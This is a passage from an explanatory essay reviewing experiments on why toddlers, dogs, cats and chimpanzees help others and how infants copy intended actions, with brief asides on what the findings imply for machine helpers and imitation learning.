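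The sample was small, with 36 children in three groups of twelve. Another 18 never reached the second phase because they would not leave their parent or helped too few times or not at all. The result therefore applies only to children who were already keen to help. Warneken and Tomasello acknowledge this and say that rewards might encourage a child who is shy or has little inclination to help.

They conclude that the children had their own motive for helping and that the cubes weakened it. If the cubes had only added a second reason to help, children who stopped receiving them should have helped about as much as those who had never received any, but they helped much less. The children may also have been annoyed that the woman stopped giving them cubes for helping, which could have temporarily reduced their helping below its normal level. The praised children helped almost as much after the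 praise stopped, but toddlers probably mind losing a toy more than losing praise.

Neither explanation would apply to a child who helped only to get cubes. Ten of the twelve rewarded children kept helping at least some of the time, and children who had never received anything helped the most.

Other experiments give the effect some support. An earlier study had found that rewards undermined later helping in six- to twelve-year-olds, and *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing* (2016) extends the finding to sharing. In a student thesis, *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas*, Zapata (2024) tried to replicate the experiment with four-year-olds and found that none of the rewarded children stopped helping. This is weak evidence either way, because most of the original toddlers did not stop either, and the original effect was a fall in how often they helped. A repeat with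 a few hundred twenty-month-olds would be far more informative, especially if some of them received cubes as unexpected presents, so that ending the rewards would not break a deal.

### Why do infants help?

According to *The roots of human altruism* (2009), infants are naturally altruistic, and upbringing shapes their helping only later. But Schlingloff-Nemecz, Tatone and Csibra (2023), in *The Representation of Third-Party Helping Interactions in Infancy*, describe a continuing debate over whether young children help because they care about others, like to see goals completed or want to interact with people. Any of these motives would lead an infant to pick up the clothespin.

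An infant who is concerned for the man wants him to have what he needs, and not as a means to something else. She should help when nobody is watching, put up with some inconvenience, and be content if somebody else helps him first. There is evidence for each. Hepach and colleagues, in *Toddlers Help Anonymously* (2016), found that infants helped just as readily when the person was absent and would not know about it. In an earlier study, Hepach's team measured two-year-olds' pupils, which widen with arousal, as an adult dropped a crayon and couldn't reach it. The children calmed down just as much when a third person returned the crayon as when they returned it themselves.

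Eighteen-month-olds rarely helped when it meant giving up a favourite possession from home, such as a hairclip, though thirty-month-olds were more willing. The younger children's reluctance is only weak evidence that they lacked concern, because plenty of adults care about strangers without giving them their favourite things.

#### Taking up the goal itself

A simpler possible explanation is goal contagion, in which seeing someone pursue a goal prompts the observer to pursue the same one. But this does not explain why infants usually hand the marker over. In studies of adults, people who have just read a short story about somebody trying to make money work harder to make money for themselves, not for the character. An infant who adopted the goal of getting the marker should likewise keep it.

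In *Infants Help a Non-Human Agent* (2013), Kenward and Gredebäck showed infants a geometric shape that moved towards something on the far side of a barrier, searched along the barrier for a way through and then knocked against it. In the control, the barrier was incomplete, so the shape could have gone round it but apparently chose not to. If infants picked up the shape's goal by imitation, they should have copied its movements, but they seldom did. Instead, they lifted the shape over the barrier, and did so more often when it had no way round. The shape had no arms or face, so infants probably don't need to match another's body to their own before they can help.

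Goal slippage is a variant that avoids the flaw. On this account, the infant represents the goal as an outcome, the marker being in the man's hand, without linking it to any particular person. Representing the outcome as a goal is enough to make her want to bring it about, as if she had thought of it herself. She then hands the marker over without caring about the man.

Goal slippage and concern predict different behavior when a man changes his mind. Suppose he drops a clothespin, reaches for it, then decides he has enough and goes back to work. A concerned infant should lose interest, while an infant whose goal has slipped should still want to finish the job, and might even protest if stopped. The original controls can't distinguish the two, because the man in them never wanted the object back. The difference matters for alignment too, since a helper that keeps pursuing goals people have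 abandoned is no longer acting for them.

Goal slippage also has trouble explaining why we don't act on every outcome we think of, unless something holds most of these impulses back. It doesn't explain why infants would care whose goal it is, either. Yet Dunfield and Kuhlmeier, in *Intention-Mediated Selective Helping in Infancy*, found that infants preferred to help a person who had earlier meant to give them a toy, even if the attempt had failed. Concern for particular people would explain this, but so would an early form of returning favours.

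#### Seeing what there is reason to do

Warneken and Tomasello treat understanding a goal and wanting to help as separate requirements. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, argue that the two are closely connected for toddlers. If Max takes an umbrella, an adult may explain this by what he wants and believes. Roessler and Perner think a young child explains it by the situation: getting wet is unpleasant, and an umbrella is a good way to stay dry. These facts are reasons for Max to take the umbrella, but also for someone else to hand it to him. A child who understands his action this way has therefore already found a reason to help.

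This would explain why the two abilities appear at about the same age. It also predicts that young children will struggle with goals that don't seem worth achieving to them, and Roessler and Perner cite evidence that they do. On their view, a rival who infers the man's goal only to thwart it is using a different kind of understanding, which probably develops later.

Roessler and Perner's account is difficult to test against its competitors, though, because they allow that a child may see a reason to help and not act on it if she is distracted or has something better to do. A child who understands and doesn't help therefore isn't a counterexample. The most useful evidence would come from goals that a child can recognise but finds pointless. Goal slippage predicts that children will help with those too, while Roessler and Perner's account predicts much less help.

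#### Enjoying company

Infants may also help because they like doing things with people. If so, they should help more when they feel they are already playing together. Barragan and Dweck tested this in 2014 by having an experimenter either roll a ball back and forth with infants or play alongside them with separate toys. Infants who had rolled the ball were significantly more likely to help her afterwards. "Stranger" may therefore be the wrong word for the man in the experiment with fourteen-month-olds, since he had played with each infant for about ten minutes before the first mishap.

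A desire for company can't easily explain why infants help a person who has left the room, unless they feel the game is still going on. It may explain more in tasks that need two people. In one such task, one partner had to push a cylinder up through a table and hold it there while the other took a toy out. In another, both had to shake a cloth to make a cube bounce. The adult stopped partway through, as instructed. All the eighteen- and twenty-four-month-olds tried at least once to bring him back in, for example by pointing at the apparatus or putting it in front of him. Warneken and Tomasello found that fourteen-month-olds sometimes did this too, but were still poor at coordinating with a partner.

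These children seem to have relied on the adult to do his part, which is closer to a joint goal than anything in the clothespin task. But like the younger infants who try to restart an interrupted game, they may only have wanted the toy or more bouncing.

#### Encouragement from parents

The remaining possibility is that infants learn to help at home. Warneken and Tomasello argued in 2006 that eighteen-month-olds were too young to have received much verbal encouragement, and that many of the tasks would have been new to them. Audun Dahl's research has weakened the first point. He reported in 2015 that families commonly encourage children between eleven and twenty-five months to help with similar tasks at home, and praise them when they do.

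If encouragement produces helping, children should help first with the kinds of task their parents ask for, and children who are encouraged more should start earlier. Laboratory experiments don't test this very directly. Two-year-olds help just as much when their parents are out of the room and nobody is urging them, but a habit learned at home could easily persist without the parent there. *Toddlers Help Anonymously* also cites evidence that children of 25 and 28 months will fix a problem before the adult has noticed it, but a child trained to help might do that too.

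The experiment with the cubes does not settle the matter either. It counts against the idea that toddlers help only for material rewards, but the parents Dahl studied mostly offered encouragement and praise, and praise did not significantly reduce helping in the cube experiment. Encouragement could also work together with concern. A child who wants the man to have his clothespin may still need someone to show her that she can help by handing it to him. That would fit the finding that fourteen-month-olds help reliably only when helping means handing something over.

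### Do infants prefer helpers?

If a disposition to help is part of human nature, infants might favour helpers before they can help anyone themselves. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that they did. Infants under a year old watched a shape with eyes try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When an experimenter offered the infants both characters, most infants reached for the helper. Some psychologists have taken findings like this as evidence of an innate moral sense.

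Attempts to repeat the result had mixed success, so ManyBabies, a consortium founded in 2015 to replicate infant research on a large scale, ran the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues report the results in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. The laboratories tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, and 567 provided usable data. Only 49% of infants chose the helper. In a control condition, in which the characters pushed an inanimate object up or down the hill, 56% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed significantly from chance or from the other.

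This is strong evidence against a sizeable preference for helpers among infants of this age, at least as measured by which character they reach for after watching this scene. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the effect is weaker than earlier studies suggested, appears later or does not exist. The analysis left out nearly half of the infants, but there is no obvious reason to think they were more likely to prefer helpers.

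An infant could understand that one character helped and still have no wish to play with it, as Schlingloff-Nemecz and colleagues point out, so the result does not show that infants fail to understand helping. Reaching for the helper also makes sense only if the infant expects it to be nice to her too, and she may not. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, infants expected a helper to act the same way in a new situation, but only towards the character it had helped before. They seem to have concluded that the helper cared about that character, not that it was helpful in general.

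Other methods have also had more success. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* used a scene with a ball and measured where infants looked instead of what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, since an infant gets only one chance to reach. The infants were also slightly older than those in the large ManyBabies study. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (Woo, 2023) found that children judged two helpers differently depending on how well the children understood the steps towards a goal. If so, an infant who has not worked out what the climber wants has no basis for preferring its helper. But both studies are much smaller than ManyBabies, and the original result also came from small studies.

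Whether infants like helpers is a separate question from whether toddlers help. The helping experiments used older children and measured what they did for a real person, not which toy they picked up. But *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review of the consortium's first decade, reports that some well-known infant findings replicate well and others don't, so it is reasonable to ask how much support each helping result has. Many experiments since 2006 have found that toddlers hand over objects that someone is reaching for. The experiments with the cabinet and the box with the flap are better evidence that infants understand goals, but they rest on comparisons of twelve infants with twelve others, as does the finding that rewards make toddlers less helpful.

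## Chimpanzees, dogs and cats when a person needs help

An animal that ignores a person in need may not have noticed the need or may not care, and one that helps may be acting from habit, past reward or attachment to that person.

Toddlers seem to notice when another needs help and to care about it, even when the other is a dog. In *Do children help dogs spontaneously?* (2023), 97 children aged two and three each met a friendly pet dog in an enclosure, with a treat or toy lying outside it. The children passed the item to the dog twice as often when the dog pawed or begged for it as when the dog ignored it. Researchers have also tested animals as helpers, but they agree much less about the results.

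### The lost sponge

Csepregi and colleagues (2026), in *Dogs’ behaviour is more similar to that of children*, tested how toddlers, pet dogs and cats responded when a parent or owner was looking for a dishwashing sponge. The caregiver handled the sponge and turned away, and an experimenter hid it while the child or animal watched. The caregiver then searched for it, repeating "I can't find it. What should I do?" without addressing the child or pet. Scientific American's *Science confirms* reports samples of 19 children aged 16 to 24 months, 38 dogs and 22 cats. Shavit-Weiner's *Dogs act more like toddlers than cats when someone needs help* gives slightly higher numbers, perhaps because some participants dropped out. In the first of three trials the sponge was covered and out of reach, in the second it was visible but out of reach, and in the third it was within reach.

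An animal may take an interest in an object just because someone else's behaviour has drawn attention to it, which psychologists call stimulus enhancement. This could lead a dog to approach the sponge or nose at it, so the researchers counted those actions separately from fetching the sponge and from "showing", which meant looking back and forth between the sponge and the caregiver.

More than 75% of the dogs and toddlers showed or fetched the sponge, according to *Dogs are more like toddlers than cats when it comes to helping* (2026), a statement from the researchers' university, ELTE. The cats paid as much attention as the others but never approached the sponge and rarely showed where it was. In a final trial, the experimenter instead hid each participant's favourite treat or toy, and the cats approached it and showed where it was as often as the dogs and toddlers did.

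The final trial rules out the possibility that cats don't signal to people. *Feline communication strategies when presented with an unsolvable task* supports this, finding that cats looked back and forth between their caregiver and a food container more often when they could not get the food out by themselves.

The cats may not have understood what their owners needed. Elisabetta Palagi, an ethologist at the University of Pisa who did not take part in the study, told Scientific American, roughly, that they understood and did not care. But a cat that wants a treat only has to know what it wants itself, and a cat that saw the search as just a person walking about and talking would behave the same way in all four trials. The cats may also have been unusually keen in the final trial, because Shavit-Weiner reports that they had gone without food for several hours beforehand.

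Csepregi and colleagues conclude that domestication and close contact with people are not enough to make an animal help spontaneously, and the cats' behavior supports this. They attribute the dogs' helpfulness to their descent from a social species and to selection during domestication. That is plausible, but experience may also matter, because even in the same house, owners rarely praise cats for fetching a ball as they do dogs.

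### Why a dog might show someone a sponge

The dogs had no special training, got no reward, and had little use for a sponge. But a dog can learn without training that its owner is pleased when it finds things. The person searching was also the dog's owner, so the dog may have wanted company or taken the worried voice as a request to do something.

In 2011, Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing objects the owner needed with objects the owner did not need. The dogs showed owners where to find objects that did not interest the dogs themselves, whether or not the owners needed them. Kaminski's team concluded that the dogs were carrying out what they took to be requests, not giving information. This seriously weakens the case for taking the sponge result as evidence of concern, because a dog that is pleased to show its owner any object would do well in both experiments.

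However, dogs do adjust how often they show a person where food is, depending on whether that person was there when it was hidden. In *Showing—intentional communication—in dogs (Canis familiaris)* (2025), Heberlein, Oberliessen and colleagues hung three boxes out of the dog's reach and put sausage in one of them while the dog watched. The owner either watched too or waited outside, then sat silently for a minute before looking for the sausage. The 21 dogs showed her the right box more often if she had been outside. The dogs may have understood that she didn't know where the food was, but Heberlein and colleagues accept that the dogs may only have learned at home that showing is more useful after the owner has been away.

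In a second experiment, 23 dogs got to know two women. The "cooperative" partner took sausage from a bowl and gave it to the dog, while the "competitive" partner called the dog's name and ate the sausage herself. The owner then hid sausage in one of the hanging boxes, and one of the women came in and sat down. Dogs showed the baited box more often to the cooperative partner and the empty boxes more often to the competitive one. Most of the dogs that showed the competitive partner an empty box favoured a particular one, which could have sent her to the wrong place.

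Excitement is an unlikely explanation, because the dogs looked at the boxes about equally often with either woman. Past reward explains why they showed food to the woman who had fed them, but not why they showed empty boxes to the other woman. They had learned about the women with a bowl on the ground, not with hanging boxes, and their behaviour did not change significantly over the test trials. Nor did misleading the other woman get them any sausage, since they got none whichever box she opened. Heberlein and colleagues suggest that dogs dislike seeing someone else get more than they do. A simpler possibility is that the dogs kept away from the baited box in her presence but still went back and forth between person and boxes as usual, and so ended up showing her empty ones. That would explain less well why dogs favoured a single box.

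Whatever the explanation, these dogs acted on what they expected each woman to do, showing food most to the one likely to give it to them. This is some evidence that they notice what a person is likely to do, but no evidence that they want to help her.

Distress may produce the opposite combination, in which an animal helps without a clear idea of what the person is trying to do. Van Bourg, Patterson and Wynne (2020), in *Pet dogs (Canis lupus familiaris) release their trapped and distressed owners*, had the owners of sixty dogs sit in a large box that a dog could open. Dogs let out an owner who was calling for help as often as they opened the box to get treats. Once the researchers accounted for which dogs were able to open the box, dogs let out an owner who was calmly reading aloud less often than one who was calling for help. The owner was in the box both times, so wanting to be with her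 cannot fully explain the difference. But a dog that becomes distressed because its owner is distressed may open the box to relieve its own distress.

Dogs have seemed less generous to people when helping means giving up a chance to feed only themselves, or working to feed someone else. Attachment to an owner evidently doesn't make a dog want to feed that person. *Dogs Do Not Show Pro-social Preferences towards Humans* reports the finding in its title, although the same researchers had earlier found that dogs would pull a tray to feed a dog they knew. In *Reward expectation drives dogs choices in a prosocial test*, sixteen dogs worked pulleys that could deliver food to themselves, to a person, to both or to neither, and they chose according to what they expected to get for themselves.

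### Chimpanzees, sticks and doors

Experiments on chimpanzees show a similar contrast between helping and feeding. The chimpanzees in the 2006 infant study were hand-reared and helped a favourite caretaker. So for *Spontaneous Altruism by Chimpanzees and Young Children* (2007), Warneken, Hare and colleagues tested 36 wild-born chimpanzees at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, using a man the chimpanzees hardly knew and who had never fed them. The man struggled with a colleague over a stick, and the colleague won and left it where the chimpanzee could reach it but the man could not. The man then either reached for the stick or only looked at it, and either held up a piece of banana to trade for it or offered nothing. Each chimpanzee had ten trials with one of these four combinations. Thirty-six 18-month-old infants went through a similar procedure, with a pen instead of the stick and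 toy cubes instead of the banana.

Chimpanzees and infants both handed over an object more often when a person reached for it. A reward made no significant difference to either. Among those who saw someone reach, 12 of 18 chimpanzees and 16 of 18 infants helped at least once. When nobody was there, the chimpanzees put the stick back outside their room in only 5 of 72 trials, so they were not just playing with it.

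This is good evidence that the chimpanzees were not helping to get banana, but past rewards could still explain their behavior, as they could in the 2006 study. Tennie, Jensen and Call (2016) point out in *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* that caregivers had sometimes rewarded chimpanzees in these studies for handing objects back. Habits formed through occasional rewards are especially likely to persist after the rewards stop, and such a habit might extend to strangers. Attachment is a less likely explanation here than in the 2006 study, because the man was almost a stranger.

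The second experiment made helping harder. Chimpanzees that had already helped had to climb 2.5 metres to get the stick, and infants had to cross a row of obstacles. Both kept helping, although the climb takes a chimpanzee little effort. This time they helped about as often whether or not the person reached for the stick. Warneken and colleagues suggest they had learned in the first experiment that he wanted it. They might equally have got used to handing sticks over, so this experiment is weak evidence about whether they were attending to his goal.

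The third experiment used a task that was much less likely to trigger an old habit. One chimpanzee could enter a room only if another, in a separate room, pulled out a peg to release the chain holding the door shut. When there was food in the room, the first chimpanzee tried to open that door. In the control, the food was behind a different door that neither could open, so releasing the chain did not help. The nine helpers could not see the food behind the first door, and they did not beg for any afterwards.

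The chimpanzees released the chain more often when it helped their partner, and the difference grew over time. Between the first two trials and the last two, the release rate rose from 67% to 89% when releasing helped and fell from 56% to 39% in the control. The overall difference was significant on a one-tailed test (p = 0.025), but on a two-tailed test it would be right at the usual 5% threshold. The helpers had also practised with the mechanism beforehand, but a habit of releasing chains would not by itself make them do so more often for a partner at the right door.

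### Why didn't chimpanzees feed each other?

Silk, Brosnan and colleagues (2005), in *Chimpanzees are indifferent to the welfare of unrelated group members*, had offered 18 chimpanzees an even easier way to be kind. A chimpanzee could pull one handle to get food for itself, or a second handle to get the same food and also feed a familiar chimpanzee opposite. In Louisiana, chimpanzees chose the second handle 58% of the time with a partner present and 56% when alone. In Texas, the figure was 48% in both conditions. None of the 18 chose the second handle significantly more often when a partner was present. In the rope-pulling experiments in *What's in it for me?* (2006), chimpanzees also acted out of self-regard, and showed neither generosity nor spite.

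Warneken and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees in the food experiments were too busy getting their own food to help, and that their partners did nothing to show they needed help. *Chimpanzees do not take advantage of very low cost opportunities* (Vonk, Brosnan and colleagues, 2008) tested this by letting chimpanzees deliver the two rewards separately. A chimpanzee could get its own food first and then send the other piece to its partner, who could beg. But 17 of 18 were as likely to send food to an empty enclosure as to a partner, and they sent less food as the experiment went on. Preoccupation with their own food therefore probably doesn't fully explain why they didn't help.

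Chimpanzees often fight over food, so competition may also explain why they sometimes don't help. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) strategically manipulate their environment to deny conspecifics access*, they turned a seesaw before releasing food so that a dominant chimpanzee could not get it. But in the 2007 experiment, chimpanzees helped a partner get food by opening a door. The helpers could not see the food, which may have mattered, but Tennie and colleagues cite a direct comparison in which chimpanzees helped others get food as often as other things.

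Tennie and colleagues think that helping and feeding only appear to differ. They argue that chimpanzees are drawn to an interesting apparatus, and that experimenters call the result helping because they have set it up to benefit somebody. They tested 13 chimpanzees from the same sanctuary, who could each pull out a peg connected to a partner's box of peanuts. Pulling the peg unlocked the box for six of them and jammed it shut for the other seven. Both groups pulled the peg in more than 80% of trials at first, but soon lost interest.

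After training, the chimpanzees whose peg unlocked the box pulled the peg in 96% of trials when they could eat the peanuts themselves, but in fewer than 10% when only a partner could.

Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Correspondence*, reply that chimpanzees in the jamming group could have eaten during training without ever learning what their peg did. In that case, the comparison between the groups means little. The criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the six chimpanzees in the other group. They had clearly learned how to release food, so ignorance of the mechanism is unlikely to explain why they hardly ever did it for a partner, though six is a small sample.

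Melis and colleagues also doubt that the chimpanzees could tell when a partner needed help. They combined six earlier experiments and found that chimpanzees helped considerably more when a partner signalled a need, by 0.73 standard deviations on average. But 63 of the 89 entries in that average come from the three 2007 experiments, so it mostly repeats their evidence. Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018), in *Correspondence*, answer that signals made their chimpanzees less likely to release the peg. But by their own averages, the chimpanzees unlocked the box in 9% of trials with a signal and 6% without one, so it would be safer to say that signals made little difference.

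The better argument for chimpanzee helping is that a chimpanzee that was only interested in a stick would have no reason to hand it over, even if an outstretched arm had drawn its attention to the stick. In another experiment that Melis and colleagues cite, a chimpanzee reached vaguely towards two tools, and its partner reliably passed the one the first chimpanzee needed for its task. A partner that filled outstretched hands out of habit would not reliably choose the right tool. This is some of the best evidence that chimpanzees can work out another's goal from its situation.

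It is much less clear whether chimpanzees want to see the goal achieved. In *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009) found that chimpanzees passed tools to one another mostly when asked. In a later study of zoo animals, *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, Nolte and Call (2021) saw only one chimpanzee pass a tool, a mother who twice gave one to her daughter, though every pair of female bonobos sometimes passed tools. A chimpanzee may learn from a request what its partner needs, or it may give something up to stop being bothered. If it can already see which tool its partner needs and still waits for a request, it probably understands the need but lacks the motive to help. But chimpanzees do not always wait. In the 2007 stick experiment, they gave 47% of their help before the man called them by name or looked back and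 forth between them and the stick, compared with 77% for the infants.

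## Infants copying what someone meant to do

A toddler who fetches a clothespin for a man uses what she understands of his goal to help him. She can use the same understanding to learn what to do with an object by watching someone else. Suppose she sees a man try to open a jar, but his hand slips off the lid. She will open the jar if she copies what he was trying to do, but not if she copies his actual movement or its result.

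Copying a movement means doing what the other person's body did. Copying a result, which psychologists call emulation, means bringing about the same change in the objects by any convenient method. Copying an aim means doing what the other person was trying to do, whether or not they succeeded. If a man opens a jar at the first attempt and a child then does the same, the child could be copying any of the three, and an observer couldn't tell which. Experimenters therefore show children failed attempts, odd methods and unnecessary steps. The distinction also matters to engineers, because a machine that learns by copying recorded actions may copy the mistakes in them.

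### Finishing a failed attempt

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested forty eighteen-month-olds with five objects he had made, so that no child could have seen them before. One was a small dumbbell that came apart if pulled hard. Another was a box with a recessed button that sounded a buzzer when pushed with a stick. With the other three, the task was to hang a loop on a prong, lower beads into a cylinder, or fit a square with a hole in it over a peg.

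One group of ten children saw the experimenter complete each action three times. A second group saw him fail three times, in a different way each time. His hand slipped off one end of the dumbbell and then the other, or the stick landed to the left of the button, then to the right, then above it. Neither his words nor his face showed that he had failed. A third group saw him handle the objects without attempting the actions, and a fourth saw no demonstration. Each child then had twenty seconds with each object.

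Children who had seen only failures completed 4.0 of the five actions on average, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen successes and 1.0 and 1.2 for the two control groups. The children who had seen only failures took about five seconds, and eight of the ten succeeded with the first object, so they had not gradually worked out what to do.

The children can't have copied the result, because they had never seen the dumbbell in two halves. They don't seem to have copied the movement either. When a child's own hands slipped off the dumbbell, she pulled harder. Meltzoff adds that children of this age can copy pointless movements, since nine of the ten who had watched him merely handle the objects repeated at least one thing he did.

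Meltzoff tested whether any outward pull on a dumbbell suggests that it comes apart, even when a machine does the pulling. He built a device with two pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled and slid off the end as the person's fingers had done. Sixty new children took part. Of those who watched a person fail, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, compared with 10% of those who watched the device. Both groups had watched closely, and none of the children fussed.

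Meltzoff concludes that eighteen-month-olds interpret people's behaviour, but not the movements of objects, in terms of goals. Seeing a mechanical device slip off the dumbbell was not enough to prompt the children to pull it apart. But no group saw the device succeed, so the children may have been unwilling to copy a machine. In the helping experiment described earlier, the infants who lifted a faceless shape over a barrier seem to have attributed a goal to something other than a person.

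A failed attempt may also teach a child about the objects rather than about what the man meant to do. A child who sees a loop beside a prong may just notice that one fits over the other. In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) made replicas of Meltzoff's objects and added two new displays. In one, a screen hid the experimenter while he worked, so infants saw the objects only before and after. In the other, he held the parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds, for example with the loop just in front of the prong, and then put them back. Nineteen-month-olds completed 54% of the actions after failed attempts and 48% after the before-and-after display. In a second experiment, seventeen-month-olds completed 44% after failed attempts and 48% after seeing the parts held close together. Neither difference was significant.

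Huang and colleagues also found that infants' first action was the right one about 60% of the time after a full demonstration in both experiments, but only 32% and 24% of the time after failed attempts. If the infants knew what the man had meant to do, it is odd that they usually began with something else. Meltzoff had looked for such trial and error in his own recordings and did not find it.

These comparisons had ten infants in each group, too few to show that two displays work equally well. Infants did significantly better after seeing failed attempts than after watching a man handle the objects, but not after seeing the before-and-after display. A man who holds a loop in front of a prong for ten seconds also looks rather as if he means to hang it there. Huang and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by Bellagamba and Tomasello, in which eighteen-month-olds completed more actions after seeing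 failed attempts than after seeing only the finished result. Twelve-month-olds seldom completed the failed actions.

The children probably learned from both the man and the objects. Copying an aim is still the best explanation of Meltzoff's result, though it is less secure than it seemed in 1995. Meltzoff says his data can't show whether the children thought about what the man intended or only about the goal of his action. Butterfill's account of a shared goal requires only the second.

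### Switching on a lamp with the head

In an earlier study, Meltzoff had shown fourteen-month-olds an adult who lit a lamp by touching it with his forehead. A week later, two-thirds of them used their heads too, although using a hand would have been easier. In 2002 György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király proposed that the infants had noticed the adult's free hands and assumed there was some reason to use the head. They had a woman pretend to be cold and put a blanket round her shoulders before lighting the lamp with her head. She either held the blanket closed with both hands or let it hang and rested her hands on the table. When her hands were free, 69% of infants copied the head touch, compared with 21% when she was holding the blanket. All the infants also used their hands.

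The method for inferring goals described earlier makes this reasoning precise. Let the woman have one of two goals: to light the lamp by any means, with a prior probability of 0.9, or to light it with her head, with a prior of 0.1. Say that she would use her head with probability 0.9 if that were her goal, but with probability 0.05 if she only wanted light and had her hands free. Then

P(wants to use her head | head touch, hands free) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.135 ≈ 0.67

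If the woman is holding a blanket, her head is the obvious way to turn on the lamp. The probability that she would use it if she only wanted light rises from 0.05 to 0.9, so the probability that she meant to use her head in particular falls to 0.10. Her head movement and its result are the same in both conditions. An infant who copied only movements or only results should therefore act the same way in both, while one who copied aims should use their own head more often after seeing the woman with her hands free.

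#### Do infants just need their hands on the table?

Markus Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation in 2011. Infants put their hands on the table to steady themselves when they bend down to a lamp, so the woman's hands must be on the table too for her action to match one they can do. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes how Paulus's team tested this. When the woman rested each hand on a ball on the table, infants often copied her, although her hands were occupied. They copied her less when she held her empty hands in the air, or when a large button fastened the blanket and her hands were free underneath it.

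Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that infants may not know what a button does and may have thought the hidden hands were busy. That is a fair objection to the button, but the balls were in plain view. However, a ball is easier to let go of than a blanket that is keeping someone warm.

Infants may have copied less when the woman's hands were occupied because the blanket around her distracted them. Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues (2012), in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants*, first repeated the original result, with 71% of infants copying when her hands were free and 29% when they were not. For a third group, she wrapped herself up five minutes earlier and kicked a ball with the infant. Her hands were just as occupied when she lit the lamp, but 11 of these 15 infants (73%) copied her. This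 is hard for Paulus's account to explain, because her hands were not on the table, and for Gergely's, because the infants had had longer to see that she could not use them. The researchers also tried adding a distraction when her hands were free, by putting red smiley faces on the table. Copying fell to 53%, but the fall was not significant.

Beisert and colleagues note that other researchers have reported the same selective copying in dogs and human-raised chimpanzees. They take this as further reason to look for an explanation that requires little reasoning, and one team has already proposed such an explanation for the dogs.

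#### Does it matter whom the adult is addressing?

Two of the three original researchers have since changed their explanation. In *Beyond rational imitation*, Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) argue that the old one was almost impossible to refute because it credited infants with the same reasoning whether or not they copied the head touch. That criticism is a little harsh, since the old explanation does predict a difference between the two conditions. But it leaves unclear why infants with free hands would bother with an awkward method that lit the lamp only about two-thirds of the times they tried it, when using their hands always worked.

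Király and colleagues now think that the difference depends on ostensive cues, because infants take them as a sign that there is something to learn. If the adult's hands are free, infants treat using the head as part of what they should learn. In their experiment, 65% of infants copied the head touch when the woman had addressed them with her hands free, and 24% when she had addressed them while holding the blanket. Infants who only saw her from a play area two metres away showed no significant difference between the two conditions. Those who copied had watched her for no longer than those who did not, which is some evidence against distraction as the explanation, although infants may have watched her without looking at her forehead.

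Heimann and colleagues found no difference, with 46% of 63 infants copying the head touch whether or not the blanket covered the experimenter's hands. Only 5% of infants touched the lamp with their heads without a demonstration, so the infants who saw one were copying it. The experimenters did not pretend to be cold, so the infants may have had no reason to think the blanket needed holding. When these infants are combined with those of Gergely, Beisert and Király in the same two conditions, 42 of 70 (60%) copied when the hands were free and 28 of 82 (34%) when they were not. This total ignores differences in method, but it suggests that infants do copy less when the hands are occupied, and that the effect is smaller than it first appeared.

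Of the 28 infants who copied the woman in Király's experiment, only three touched the lamp with their foreheads, as she had. The others used a mouth, nose or cheek, or just brought their heads close to it. Infants copied her much less in a further condition, when she stopped two centimetres short and the lamp stayed dark. They seem to have learned a method for getting a result ("touch it with your head"). The evidence that they also worked out the woman's aim is the difference in their copying when her hands were free and when they were occupied, and the distraction experiment leaves that evidence in doubt.

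Infants of this age may find exact movements too hard to copy. In *Human Toddlers’ Attempts to Match Two Simple Behaviors Provide No Evidence* (2012), only two of ten children aged 13 to 15 months copied an adult who raised a forearm, although nine of the ten made the same movement to eat cereal.

### Copying steps that do nothing

According to *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool by Observation?* (2016), infants tend to reproduce only the result when the adult's method seemed accidental ("Whoops") rather than intended ("There"). They seem to attend to what the adult meant to do, though a disappointed tone of voice might be enough to discourage them from copying the method.

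Older children can be much less selective. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and three- to four-year-olds how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, using some steps that helped and others that did nothing. When the box was opaque, the chimpanzees copied all the steps about as often as children do, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature to the Shared Intentionality* (2023). When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees could see which steps were useless and tended to skip them, while the children kept copying them.

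Psychologists call copying useless steps over-imitation. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* (2021) reports that researchers have found it in several cultures but not in chimpanzees, bonobos or orangutans. *The direct perception hypothesis* (2014) mentions a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times. Adults copy useless steps more faithfully than preschoolers do, according to *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* (2012).

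The chimpanzees' behaviour is good evidence that they copy results, but not that they understand the demonstrator's aim. They want the food anyway, and they can see how to get it when the box is transparent. It is less clear what the children copy. Researchers usually record which steps a child repeats, not how she moves, so over-imitation may not involve copying movements.

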